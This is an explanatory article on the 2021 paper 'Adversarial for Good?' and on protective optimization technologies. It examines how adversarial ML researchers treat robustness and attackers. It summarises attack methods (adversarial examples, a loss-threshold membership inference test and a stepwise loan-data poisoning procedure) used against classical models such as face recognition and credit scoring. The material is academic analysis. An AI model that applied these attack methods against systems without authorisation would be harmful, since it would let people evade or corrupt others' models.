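# The 2021 paper "Adversarial for Good?" on the values of adversarial machine learning research

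## What does the paper argue, and what does a reader need to know first?

*Adversarial for Good?* (2021) is a short workshop paper about the values of researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. It argues that most people in the field assume that a system should resist attack whatever its use, and that attackers are in the wrong and defenders in the right. According to the paper, these assumptions make it hard to see that an attack might protect people from surveillance or control, and even harder to build such an attack.

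Kendra Albert, Maggie Delano, Bogdan Kulynych and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar contributed equally to "Adversarial for Good?". Albert came from law, Delano from engineering, Kulynych from computer science and Siva Kumar from industry, at Microsoft. Kulynych posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 11 July 2021 and a revision on 15 September. The paper was presented at *A Blessing in Disguise*, a workshop at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Two of the workshop's organisers, Yinpeng Dong and Tianyu Pang, were lead authors on papers in the sample the four had studied, so the four were partly addressing people whose work they had examined. Other writers usually cite the paper as "Albert et al.", but that label also fits its direct forerunner, a 2020 paper by Albert, Siva Kumar and two others.

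### What an attack is, and who might carry one out

A machine learning model learns statistical patterns from training data and applies them to new inputs, and it can be attacked at both stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies the attacks by what the attacker wants (to stop a system from working, to make it give wrong outputs, or to get confidential information out of it) and by what the attacker knows and controls. These categories don't depend on whether the attacker has a good reason. Any of these attacks could come from a thief or from someone the system watches or judges.

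An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective uses, that for a model f and almost any photograph x, there is a change δ so faint that x + δ looks the same to a person, but f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). This happens because models trained in the usual way rely on faint statistics of the image that human perception discards. The changes also tend to transfer, meaning that one computed against a model the attacker can inspect often fools another that the attacker cannot. This matters to people subjected to a system, because they can seldom inspect it. For example, someone whose employer searches the web with face recognition software could alter their photographs before posting them so that the software fails to find a match.

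Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker changes or adds training data so that the model behaves differently. For example, a person could alter their photos before posting them online, and a company's model trained on the scraped photos would then learn a false version of that person's face.

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Training lowers a model's error, or loss, on the records it trains on, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that uses this and takes little compute. The attacker measures the model's loss on a record and concludes that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training records. A patient could use this method to check whether a company had trained a model on her medical file.

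In model inversion, an attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct what a typical member of one of its classes looks like, such as the face that goes with a name. The resulting images resemble the training data without reproducing it. A person on a watchlist might use this technique to show that the model behind the list contains a recognisable likeness of them. Model extraction is a different attack, in which the attacker tries to recover the model's architecture or parameters.

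Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working as its operator intends when somebody attacks it. Much of the later argument depends on the operator being part of this definition. If the employer's software still matches the altered photographs, it is more robust, and the employee is the attacker it has defeated. Robustness is also hard to secure permanently. The widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can give for some of their methods, so most defences are ones that seem to work in practice, and a new attack may break them.

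### Safe from whom?

In February 2020, Albert and Siva Kumar had published *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* with Jonathon Penney of the Citizen Lab in Toronto and Bruce Schneier of the Harvard Kennedy School. They argued that securing a system takes options away from the people subject to it. A defence can therefore suppress dissent or block research into a system's harms, even if its designers intended neither.

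They began from an old claim in the study of technology. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, discussed the idea that one can judge machines and structures by the forms of power and authority they embody, as well as by their efficiency. Winner's best-known example is the low bridges over the parkways between New York City and Long Island. Buses could not pass under them, which kept out people who relied on public transport, mostly poorer New Yorkers of colour. (Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, in a 1999 article that Albert and colleagues also cite, put the bridges among the "urban legends" of the discipline.)

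"Adversarial for Good?" takes the idea of legibility from the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott. Legibility is the process by which states turn tangled local practices into a standard system that officials can read from a distance. Scott's lead essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives an everyday example. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. Locals manage well with these names, but an ambulance dispatcher would not. On state maps, the road is Route 77.

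States also imposed permanent surnames so that officials could identify people for taxation and conscription. When Florence tried to register its inhabitants and their wealth in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, but only a tenth of those in the countryside did. The project failed largely because people deliberately delayed complying. Scott thinks legibility can do good as well as harm, since a state needs it to deliver welfare as much as to watch its enemies. But people who are illegible to officials are harder to control, and some have stayed illegible on purpose.

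Albert and colleagues see machine learning as a way to make people legible at great scale. Face recognition lets a machine compare faces, which once took a person, and it appeals to institutions that want to control large populations. The people in the pictures may have no practical way to opt out. For example, Clearview AI, which scraped public images from the internet to identify strangers, required anyone who wanted to opt out to send an image of their government ID.

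In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on defending machine learning, which it said must be "safe and incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues asked who it should be safe from and who would be deceiving it. A face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, and security researchers call both attackers.

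Albert and colleagues then described three attacks that a society might want. People could use membership inference to find out whether a face recognition provider held their picture, and so whether they could bring a court case. Photographers could use adversarial examples to publish pictures of a protest without exposing the protesters to automatic identification; a project called EqualAIs already altered images to make software less likely to detect a face in them. Where a lender's model is closed to inspection, retrieving it by attack may be one of the only ways to find out whether its decisions depend on race or gender. Albert and colleagues classed this as model inversion, though Vassilev and colleagues call it model extraction.

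Defences may also make surveillance harsher, and the 2020 paper illustrates this with an arms race in four steps. A surveillance state uses face recognition on a peaceful protest, and dissidents put on masks. The state adopts software that can recognise covered faces, and the dissidents switch to clothing with adversarial patterns. The state adopts a newly released toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu that can help defend against such clothing, and the dissidents try 3D-printed adversarial glasses. The state then stops using faces and identifies people by their irises or gait. Each of the state's moves draws on published research or tools, and the people who made those tools need not have had a protest in mind, though Albert and colleagues granted that the scenario may look far-fetched.

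"Adversarial for Good?" directed most of its remedies at companies. Drawing on efforts to restrain sellers of commercial spyware, it asked vendors to commit to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, to refuse clients with poor records, and not to harden a system against people resisting its abuse. It acknowledged that voluntary practices had struggled to stop authoritarian governments from misusing spyware.

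### The argument in steps

By 2021, criticism had shifted from vendors to researchers. In *Adversarial for Good?*, four authors explain why a field so good at attacks has built so few for the people who might need them.

1. Some machine learning systems now in use do harm, by surveilling and controlling people or by deciding about them unjustly.
2. Attacks can disrupt such systems, and people can also use them to contest a decision or to audit the system that made it.
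3. Most work on these uses comes from outside the core of adversarial machine learning.
4. The cause of the neglect must lie in the field's non-epistemic values, meaning the moral, social and political values that shape research.
5. The statements that researchers wrote about the social impact of their papers give a view of those values.
6. If the field is to take up beneficial attacks, it must reframe its goals.

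"Adversarial for Good?" considers harms well beyond face recognition, drawing on legal and social research into automated scoring, hiring and home ownership. Related work includes protective optimization technologies (POTs), tools that people affected by a system use to change its inputs from outside and reduce the harm it does. Kulynych and three colleagues presented POTs at a 2020 conference on fairness and accountability. Other tools include Fawkes, which alters personal photographs to hinder face recognition.

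The same calculation can produce an adversarial example that hides a dissident or one that hides a burglar. Nothing in the technique itself leads researchers to side with the operator, so it is natural to look for the cause in their values.

The authors looked for evidence of those values in papers from NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, which in 2020 required every submission to include a broader impact statement, a section on ethical and social consequences. They read the 91 papers on attacks and robustness, coded the statements by hand, and concluded that most researchers in the field held the two assumptions.

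One of the values that "Adversarial for Good?" describes is "robustness as a final value". In ethics, a final value is something worth having for its own sake rather than for what it brings about. A researcher who valued robustness only for its results would first have to ask what the system does. Making a tumour detector harder to fool helps patients, whereas making a system for tracking dissidents harder to fool helps whoever is tracking them. A researcher who holds robustness as a final value counts both as improvements without needing to ask what either system does.

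The other assumption is that people who attack systems are normatively bad and people who defend them are good. This rules out the cases that Albert and colleagues had described the year before, in which the attacker is a protester or a rejected borrower.

### Epistemic values, other values and neutrality

The phrase "non-epistemic values" comes from the philosophy of science. Epistemic values relate to knowledge, such as predictive accuracy, simplicity, scope and agreement with other accepted theories. Philosophers tend to regard these values as harmless because they see them as signs that a theory is true. Non-epistemic values, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* calls contextual values, include justice, equality and the conservation of nature.

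Philosophers disagree about where in research such values may play a role. They could influence which problems scientists choose, how they gather evidence, which theories they accept, or how people use the results. Only the influence on evidence and acceptance is contentious. Almost everyone agrees that the interests of scientists, funders and society affect which problems get studied. The claim in *Adversarial for Good?* is mostly of this less contentious kind, since it concerns which attacks researchers study and what they hope the results will do. A reader can therefore accept it without doubting the theorems.

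Some philosophers go further. Helen Longino, whom the paper cites, has argued that even standard epistemic values such as simplicity and consistency bring politics with them, and has proposed alternatives such as applicability to human needs and the diffusion of power. On that view, there is no clean line between epistemic and non-epistemic values.

"Adversarial for Good?" argues that values shape machine learning too, even though much of the field's progress takes the form of higher scores on shared tests. It draws on *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019), which examines how deep learning came to dominate. The usual explanation is that a deep learning model did strikingly well in the 2012 ImageNet contest, a test of image recognition, and researchers followed the evidence. Dotan and Milli argue that the contest also changed what counted as evidence,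 because researchers began to evaluate models in settings with abundant data and computing power, where deep learning does best. Evaluating models this way gives an advantage to whoever has the data and the computers. It favours the centralisation of power and works against privacy and environmental sustainability, even if no individual researcher wants this. When people mistake such a shift for objective progress, they accept its values by default without noticing them.

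Robustness can be treated the same way. A defence scores better if it keeps a model accurate under attack, whatever the model is for. A researcher can report that score, claim no view about how others will use the work, and feel neutral. The four authors argue that this researcher has still made securing systems the goal, which makes it difficult even to conceive of tools for disrupting the status quo. Reframing the goal means asking what a system does, and to whom, before treating its resistance to attack as an achievement.

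## How did the authors measure the field's values, and does the evidence carry the conclusion?

*Adversarial for Good?* uses broader impact statements from NeurIPS 2020 as its evidence for what researchers value. NeurIPS wanted the statements to cover both good and bad consequences, but researchers whose work was very theoretical or general could write that the requirement did not apply to them. The statements did not count towards the page limit or have to meet any standard of quality. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings and found a mean length of 169 words.

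### From 1,918 papers to 91

The four authors began with the NeurIPS website's list of 1,918 accepted papers. They filtered it automatically, keeping titles that contained "adversar", "robust", "poison", "steal" or "attack" and dropping those with "generative adversarial", which refers to a way of training two networks against each other and has nothing to do with attackers. That left 154 papers. The authors then checked these by hand and kept 91 that they judged to be about interference with a model's working: adversarial examples, poisoning, model stealing, and defences against these. Sixteen of the 91 were spotlights, a distinction NeurIPS gives to papers with high review scores.

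All four authors read most of the spotlights, took notes on themes, and settled on three recurring assumptions: that machine learning systems should resist attack, that attackers are bad and defenders good, and that technology is neutral. They turned these into questions and added simpler ones, such as whether a statement named any harm or cited other work. Each author then independently coded, or labeled, all 16 spotlights. Two randomly assigned authors coded each of the other 75 papers, for a total of 214 readings. Where coders disagreed, they discussed the paper until they reached consensus. They dropped the question about neutrality because they could not answer it reliably from the statements.

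In three of the 91 papers, the only statement was that the work was theoretical or had no foreseeable consequences for society. The table gives the main results for the other 88.

| Content of the statement | Yes | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly restates conclusions or future work | 58 | 30 | – |
| Names a negative impact | 45 | 43 | – |
| Discusses the ethics of doing the research | 5 | 83 | – |
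| Robustness as a final value | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Attackers bad, defenders good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

Security was the negative impact researchers named most often (23 statements), and they usually worried that somebody would misuse a published attack. Thirteen statements named other harms to society, and five named the environmental impact of computing. Only 36 statements gave a specific example of how people might use the work. Most of these examples involved self-driving cars or healthcare, where almost everyone would want a model to be robust.

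The 11 statements that did not treat robustness as a final value often described its worth as depending on the system. Huanrui Yang and colleagues, whose defence combines several models with different weaknesses, wrote that "there is no machine learning technique for improving robustness" that works only for good ends. *Adversarial for Good?* quotes this as a welcome exception but objects that it still treats the technology as neutral. The four authors think a technique can favour some people over others even if anyone is free to use it.

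The authors also recorded who funded the research. Of the 91 papers, 60 had non-military government funding, 32 (35%) had military funding and 28 had industry funding, and many had more than one source. The authors thought it too simple to say that military money leads directly to offensive technology, but they noted that researchers generally did not discuss how their funding might affect their work's impact. The authors did not report whether military-funded papers were more likely to treat robustness as a final value. Without that comparison, the funding figures can't show that funders shaped the values in the statements.

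### Do most researchers hold both assumptions?

"Adversarial for Good?" claims in its abstract that most adversarial machine learning researchers at NeurIPS treat robustness as a final value and assume that attackers are bad and defenders good. The figures support the first part of this claim. The coders found robustness treated as a final value in 62 of 88 statements (70%), or 85% of the 73 they could classify. They found the assumption about attackers and defenders in only 38 of the 88 (43%), which is a majority only among the 46 statements that took a side (83%).

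The authors did not publish how many statements expressed both assumptions. The number is at most 38 (43%) and could be as low as 12 (14%), since 62 + 38 − 88 = 12.

Some of the researchers behind the 42 unclear statements probably think attackers are bad. If only seven of them did, the total would rise to 45, a bare majority of the 88. But that is a guess about people who did not express a view, and the abstract's claim also requires enough of the same people to treat robustness as a final value. The wording in the body of the paper is more careful. It reports that "a little less than half" of the statements cast attackers as bad, and the conclusion attributes only the belief about robustness to most researchers.

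### What can a short paragraph reveal?

The conclusion of *Adversarial for Good?* opens with the condition "If broader impact statements are an accurate statement of values", and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault in which the vast majority of NeurIPS authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. There was little official guidance, and Ashurst and colleagues suggest that some researchers may have confused the requirement with the impact sections of grant applications, which often ask for benefits. A researcher who made that mistake would naturally have written that the work made models more robust. Researchers also had reasons to focus on risks that were minor or did not threaten their own interests.

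The coders' figures add to this doubt. Only 30 statements did more than restate their papers' conclusions or future work, so at least 32 of the 62 coded as treating robustness as a final value were mainly restatements. If a paper presents a better defence, a summary of its result will look like a commitment to robustness, whatever its authors think about surveillance.

The label "final value" also fits some of what it covers poorly. The four authors report that the statements they had in mind often called robustness a prerequisite for using AI in high-risk or safety-critical settings. But a researcher who wants robustness so that cars don't crash values it for its results, not for its own sake. The label seems to show that the researcher did not ask whether robustness might be bad in some other system. That is still a useful finding, but a weaker one, because people leave things out for many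 reasons.

An omission is stronger evidence, though, when researchers have been asked about the subject. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied 100 highly cited ICML and NeurIPS papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, before NeurIPS required impact statements. They found no reference to potential negative impacts in 98 of them. About half of the impact statements in the 2020 attack and robustness papers named one. The samples differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that researchers will write about harm when a conference tells them to. The harm they named most often in 2020 was an attack, and few mentioned that a successful defence might do harm. This is fairly good evidence that the possibility seldom occurred to them, but much weaker evidence that they had considered it and sided with the operator.

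### The coders and the sample

The four coders also made the paper's argument. They expected certain results, and their final results included the 16 spotlights from which they had drawn their codes. This doesn't make their labels wrong, but it makes it important to know how often two coders agreed before discussing their answers, and they did not publish that figure.

A raw percentage of agreement would not have been enough, because coders can agree by chance. Two people labelling statements at random, in the same proportions as the final results for robustness as a final value (70% yes, 13% no, 17% unclear), would agree about 54% of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, a statistic that is 0 when coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Birhane and colleagues had two people code 40% of the papers they studied and reported a kappa of 0.45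 for the values in each paper, which they called moderate. For the more concrete questions about social need and negative impacts, their kappas were 0.60 and 0.79. They also published all their annotations and a statement about their own backgrounds and viewpoints. "Adversarial for Good?" had at least two people code every paper, so its authors could have calculated kappa too. They did publish their questions and the list of 91 papers, so others can recode the statements.

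Judging by their titles, around a dozen of the 91 papers on the list may not be about security. One is *Adversarial Blocking Bandits*. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, and "adversarial" usually means that the rewards may follow any pattern, including the worst one for the learner. No attacker is required. Another paper, *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple*, is about estimating an average from data with extreme or corrupted values. The mathematics is close to that of data poisoning, but the paper is not obviously about securing a deployed system.

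These papers may have made the authors' case look weaker than it is. A theorist working on bandits has no reason to comment on attackers' morals, so the coders would probably have marked the statement as unclear. If 12 such papers were among the 42 unclear ones, removing them would raise the share of statements that portray attackers as bad from 43% to 50%, which is still not "most".

Other choices could have excluded the kind of work whose absence the authors wanted to explain. The title filter would have rejected *Fawkes: Protecting Privacy against Unauthorized Deep Learning Models*, the paper on the tool that alters personal photographs, and *POTs: Protective Optimization Technologies*, because neither title contains any of the five search strings. Neither was a NeurIPS paper, but the coders would never have seen a NeurIPS paper with a similar title. The authors also excluded attacks on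 the privacy of training data, such as membership inference, even though their conclusion lists testing for the "inclusion of training data without consent" among the beneficial uses of attacks. The study therefore can't show whether researchers who study those attacks are more sympathetic to attackers or see them as a threat to the people in the data.

Finally, the study has no comparison group. "Adversarial for Good?" concludes that adversarial machine learning shares the values of the wider field, but it did not apply its questions to the rest of that field. In a sample of 300 statements from across NeurIPS 2020, Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 21% discussed robustness and reliability, 24% discussed bias and 19% discussed privacy. Ashurst and colleagues, who report those figures, also counted words in all the statements and found "malicious" 113 times and "surveillance"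 79 times. These studies show that robustness was a common concern, but not whether researchers elsewhere asked who would benefit from it. If, say, 70% of statements on image recognition treated accuracy as good whatever the system is for, the finding would be about how computer scientists write and would reveal little about people who study attacks in particular. Researchers could check this with the dataset that Ashurst and colleagues released.

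### Could someone repeat the study on newer papers?

Repeating the analysis on later conferences would be harder, because NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The new checklist asked whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts, and they could answer no. They could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted toward the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. In its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*, NeurIPS expected authors to discuss such impacts and, where they found any, ways to mitigate them.

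In its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist, does not require a section on broader impacts, and counts any discussion of harms towards the nine-page limit. Parts of the conference's code of ethics fit the argument of "Adversarial for Good?". The code strongly discourages work that could be used to deny people their right to privacy, which might cover a more robust system for tracking dissidents. But it also says that researchers who expose a vulnerability should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. For someone building a tool against face recognition, that could mean telling the company how to defeat the tool.

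With no separate statements to read, researchers might look for values in the papers themselves. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) uses word lists to detect ten research values in sentences from abstracts. The team gathered 226,600 papers from 2013 to 2022 and tested the lists on sentences it had labelled by hand. The F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 out of a maximum of 1. A tool like this can track how often researchers mention a value. It is less suited to detecting when they treat robustness as a final value, because the evidence is largely a question they did not raise. Birhane and colleagues had found that keyword searches and simple classifiers missed subtly expressed values, and argued that people still had to read the papers.

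### Do these values explain the neglect?

Measuring researchers' values, however accurately, would not show that those values keep the field from building protective attacks. The authors reach that claim by elimination before presenting any data, writing that the reason for the neglect of such attacks "must be of moral, social, and political nature". They did not count how many of the 91 papers developed a protective use, or check whether researchers who doubted that robustness is always good were more likely to develop one.

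Several other causes could produce the same neglect. Protective attacks may be harder to build, since the person who needs one usually can't inspect the system it has to fool. Testing an attack on a company's live product may carry legal risks. Career incentives may also favour other work, so a researcher who sympathises with protesters could still write the paper that reviewers are likely to accept. In the highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues read, the most common values were performance (96% of papers), generalization (89%), building on past work (88%) and quantitative evidence (85%), and no paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. A new defence that beats the previous best score fits that list well.

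The authors might reply that a reward system embodies values too, much as Dotan and Milli argued about the tests that helped deep learning to dominate. That seems right, but it locates the values in the institutions around researchers rather than in researchers' beliefs. Funding and choice of topics would then be better evidence than a paragraph in which researchers describe their own work. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, examined 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found that 44% had documented ties to military or surveillance uses, and that about 30% of those sponsors did not disclose the ties publicly. They also cite Kalluri and colleagues (2025), who found that computer vision research focuses disproportionately on humans and their activities, and so directly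 enables surveillance.

Both findings make it more plausible that money and habit draw researchers towards the people who operate surveillance systems. But the findings concern computer vision as a whole, and a sponsor's military contract does not show that the sponsor influenced anyone's choice of project. A researcher who never built a protective tool may have lacked the funding, the access or the idea, and these studies can't show which.

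## How does the paper build on protective optimization technologies?

*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) proposed protective optimization technologies (POTs), which people affected by a system use to change its inputs from outside. Rebekah Overdorf, Kulynych, Ero Balsa, Carmela Troncoso and Seda Gürses wrote the first version, and all but Balsa presented a much revised version in January 2020. Of these five, only Kulynych also worked on *Adversarial for Good?*.

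### What fairness methods miss

Kulynych and colleagues, who proposed POTs, were arguing with researchers who study algorithmic fairness. These researchers usually constrain an algorithm so that its errors or decisions fall evenly on different groups, and they rely on whoever runs the system to apply the constraint. Kulynych and colleagues objected that some harm doesn't appear in an algorithm's decisions about its users. The navigation app Waze, for example, could treat all its drivers equally and still fill a small town's streets with traffic, harming residents who may not even use the app.

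Economists call this an externality, a cost that a system imposes on users, non-users or their surroundings and that its operator does not bear. The team put it in symbols. Let θ stand for a system's settings, U(θ) for what the operator gains from them and B(θ) for the real benefit to society. Even a well-meaning operator can only work with an estimate of B. If it chooses the settings θ\*, but would have chosen θ° had it known the true B, the externality is

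ΔB = B(θ\*) − B(θ°)

A negative ΔB means society is worse off than it would have been with a better-informed operator. For a class of well-behaved functions, the team estimated that this loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the operator's estimate.

This formula misses some of what the team wanted to call externalities. If the operator knows B perfectly, ΔB is zero by definition. But the team also had in mind face recognition surveillance that treats every skin colour alike and still takes away the whole population's privacy. That harm comes from the system's purpose, so comparing two versions of the same system won't reveal it. *Adversarial for Good?* is also most concerned with this kind of harm.

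Operators may not be well-meaning, either. In a short position paper based on the POTs work, *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) pointed out that Uber could give all its drivers an equal chance of finding riders while keeping their wages low. They wanted regulation, taxation or democratic control to make operators bear such costs, and offered POTs for cases where that doesn't happen. They also criticised research on stopping users from gaming these systems, citing findings that such protection reinforces inequality and mostly benefits operators. *Adversarial for Good?* makes a similar criticism of adversarial machine learning research as a whole.

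### How a POT works

The people who suffer a harm deploy the POT themselves. They know what the system does to them and what they would prefer, and they don't have to wait until the operator has a reason to help. A POT may eliminate the harm, mitigate it, or shift it to where it does less damage. If the operator blocks the POT, this can expose how much the operator wants to keep its control.

People were already doing this. Uber drivers switched off their apps together, waited for the apparent shortage to push up fares, and switched them on again. Pokémon Go players in rural areas added false parks and footpaths to the public map the game uses, so that more creatures would appear nearby. An artist designed a scarf that software classifies as a face. Kulynych and colleagues listed 17 such tools and tricks, classing ten as rules of thumb, six as optimization and one as a mixture.

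To design a new POT, the team turned the choice of inputs into a calculation. Let x be the inputs the system would normally receive, x′ the changed inputs, and C(x → x′) the cost of changing them. B is now the benefit as the POT's users define it. They look for an x′ that keeps C(x → x′) low and makes B(θ′) high, given that

θ′ = arg max U(x′, θ), taken over all settings θ

The operator receives the changed inputs and picks the settings that serve it best. The POT's users change only the inputs, not the settings, so they look for inputs that will lead the operator, acting in its own interest, to a result they can accept. This nests one optimization problem inside another, because the designer has to work out how the operator would respond to each candidate x′ before judging whether it works.

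The operator in this model adapts to the new inputs but doesn't look for the people who changed them. An August 2018 draft by Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues instead used a game in which the operator and the protectors could each plan around the other's strategy. The final model is simpler but leaves out arms races.

### Poisoning a bank's data to correct its errors

The team's main example for adversarial machine learning is a bank that predicts which loan applicants will repay. They simulated the bank using records of 1,000 German loans, 70% of which were repaid. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on 800 records and tested it on the remaining 200. It was right 75.5% of the time, not far above the roughly 70% a bank would get by approving everybody. The POT was meant to help applicants with little money in their accounts whom the model rejected even though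 they would have repaid.

The POT needs a group of volunteers who can afford to borrow. They take out loans and repay them, the bank adds the loans to its records, and the model learns from them when the bank retrains it. The team chose the loans in four steps:

1. They took repaid loans from outside the target group and generated every variation of the details that could be changed.
2. They dropped any application that the current model would refuse, since a volunteer can't repay a loan the bank never made.
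3. For each remaining application, they retrained the model with that one loan added. They scored the result by the model's error on the target group, with a second term meant to limit the effect on everyone else.
4. They added the loans with the best scores, up to a fixed number.

Adding ten loans, equal to 1.25% of the training data, reduced wrongful refusals in the target group by nine. When the team simulated other customers borrowing before the bank retrained, the reduction fell to seven. Wrongful refusals for everyone else did not change on average. However, the model also approved more people in the target group who would not repay. These wrongful approvals rose sharply with the seventh added loan, when the added loans began to change how the model treated a loan's purpose.

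This is data poisoning, but attackers usually poison data to raise a model's average error or to make it fail on particular inputs, whereas here the volunteers lower its error for a group of people. Kulynych and colleagues wrote that their use of poisoning "is not adversarial". In the 2018 draft, Overdorf and colleagues had instead called the bank the adversary. Both descriptions conflict with the assumption that attackers are bad and defenders good. If a defence made the bank's model ignore ten odd-looking loans, the model would be more robust, but the bank would keep refusing the nine applicants.

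The draft also included an attack that a single applicant could carry out by changing the amount, length or stated purpose of the loan until the model approved it. The altered application is an adversarial example in the ordinary sense. The draft's method found an acceptable application for everyone the simulated bank had refused. Kulynych, Overdorf and colleagues left this attack out of the final paper, but their released code still contains it, labeled "gaming".

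None of this shows that the poisoning attack would work on a real bank. The team assumed that the POT's designers had the bank's training data and could retrain copies of its model. They defended this assumption by arguing that poisoning that works on one model often works on others, especially simple ones. In *Optimizing the Crisis*, a 2019 Phenomenal World interview with two of the team, Overdorf called the poisoning "maybe an unrealistic attack" because many people would have to take out potentially bad loans.

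The data also represent modern lending poorly. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset, the records are a sample of actual loans from 1973 to 1975 with bad loans heavily oversampled, and the widely used version had severe coding errors. Every record is a loan that a bank made, so the data contain no real refusals, and the nine people whom the attack rescued had all received their loans in the 1970s. The dataset is still a common choice, and a survey cited in *Representation Fidelity* (2026) ranks it as the third most used in fairness research.

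### Keeping drivers out of Leonia

A POT need not involve machine learning. For example, navigation apps sent drivers through Leonia, New Jersey, when the nearby highway to the George Washington Bridge was slow. In January 2018, Leonia barred non-residents from using some of its streets as shortcuts, according to the Associated Press report *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*. That August, Judge Bariso ruled for the state's Department of Transportation, which had not given the permission Leonia needed.

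Kulynych and colleagues looked for a way to deter drivers from cutting through Leonia without closing the town to them. They modeled Leonia as a network of 251 junctions and 661 road segments, and assumed that Waze sends drivers through whenever the town is quicker than the highway. Crossing the town took four minutes, so the diversion began when highway traffic slowed to about 31 mph. They then searched for the cheapest set of streets to slow down, by lower speed limits, speed bumps or other means, so that no route through town would be faster than the highway.

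If the town could increase the travel time on each street by up to 25%, Waze would not divert drivers until highway traffic slowed to 26 mph. With increases of up to 75%, that threshold fell to 19 mph. Residents' own trips also take longer, and the method fails once the highway comes to a halt. The calculation is standard in operations research, and what might be called the attack consists of road signs and speed bumps.

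### What the 2021 paper takes from POTs

*Adversarial for Good?* cites the POTs paper twice, once among proposals for correcting unfair outcomes from outside, and once, with two other papers, to support the claim that adversarial machine learning offers "a natural toolbox" for protesting and contesting systems' decisions. The four authors treat POTs as evidence that this work can be done, so they think its scarcity in the core of the field needs explaining.

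*Adversarial for Good?* carries over the POTs team's suspicion that researchers side with a system's operator by default. The team thought fairness researchers trusted the operator to repair its system, and the later paper finds security researchers protecting the operator from everyone else. The POTs team designed tools to use against the companies that run the systems and tested them in simulations, while *Adversarial for Good?* studies a research community and contains no tool.

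The POTs paper is useful but limited evidence for the toolbox claim. Its credit simulation shows that a poisoning attack can reduce a group's wrongful refusals, at least on a small model that the attacker can copy. But Leonia's speed bumps and most of the 17 examples need no expertise in attacking models. Some of the neglect that *Adversarial for Good?* attributes to values might instead exist because drivers and residents often manage without specialists. This explanation is less plausible for face recognition, where someone has to compute a pattern that reliably fools the software.

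The POTs team also may not have worked outside the field. In the Phenomenal World interview, Overdorf described a background in using machine learning to attack private systems, and said that Kulynych studied adversarial machine learning. The team published at a fairness conference, so "outside" may better describe where protective work appears than who does it.

### The cautions that did not carry over

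The POTs team was quite critical of its own proposal. The interventions in both case studies shift harm onto other people. Drivers whom Leonia turns away will probably go through another town, and the bank in the credit case makes more loans that borrowers can't repay. *Stirring the POTS*, a short chapter by Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa, goes further and concedes that POTs may reproduce all the harmful effects of the systems they oppose. Some people will disagree with whatever benefit a POT aims at, or lose by it.

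Kulynych and colleagues also worried about arms races. They expected that if several groups deployed competing POTs, those with the most knowledge and resources would build the most effective ones, leaving less power to the people who needed them most. Operators can also retaliate. Overdorf and colleagues noted in the 2018 draft that Waze might ban accounts that report false incidents, which is worst for people who depend on access. *POTS* (2020), a post on Adrian Colyer's computer science research blog, accepts that the problem POTs address is real but doubts that they are the answer, since an arms race with a large company looks hard to win.

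The credit experiment assumes that getting a loan is good for the applicant. But lenders who price by risk charge poorer people more, and expensive credit can lead them to lose their property in the long run. The team cited work that calls this "predatory inclusion" and was unsure whether any technical intervention could counteract it. Gürses told Phenomenal World that POTs were necessary but not sufficient, and that it was not easy to say whether a POT should help people into such a system.

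*Adversarial for Good?* mentions predatory inclusion only as something attacks could help detect. It does not consider that a successful attack might draw people into it, and it does not discuss shifted harm or arms races. Its authors must have known about these problems, since Kulynych had helped write the cautions, and Albert and Siva Kumar had described an arms race between protesters and a surveillance state. The paper is short, and its claim about researchers' values doesn't depend on every protective attack being a good idea.

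The omission matters more for the paper's advice. "Adversarial for Good?" argues that researchers should stop treating robustness as good regardless of what the system does, and the same test should apply to attacks. A researcher judging the credit attack would have to count the bank's losses, the risk to the volunteers who borrow, and the debts of applicants who got loans they could not repay.

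## How was the paper received, and have protective attacks worked?

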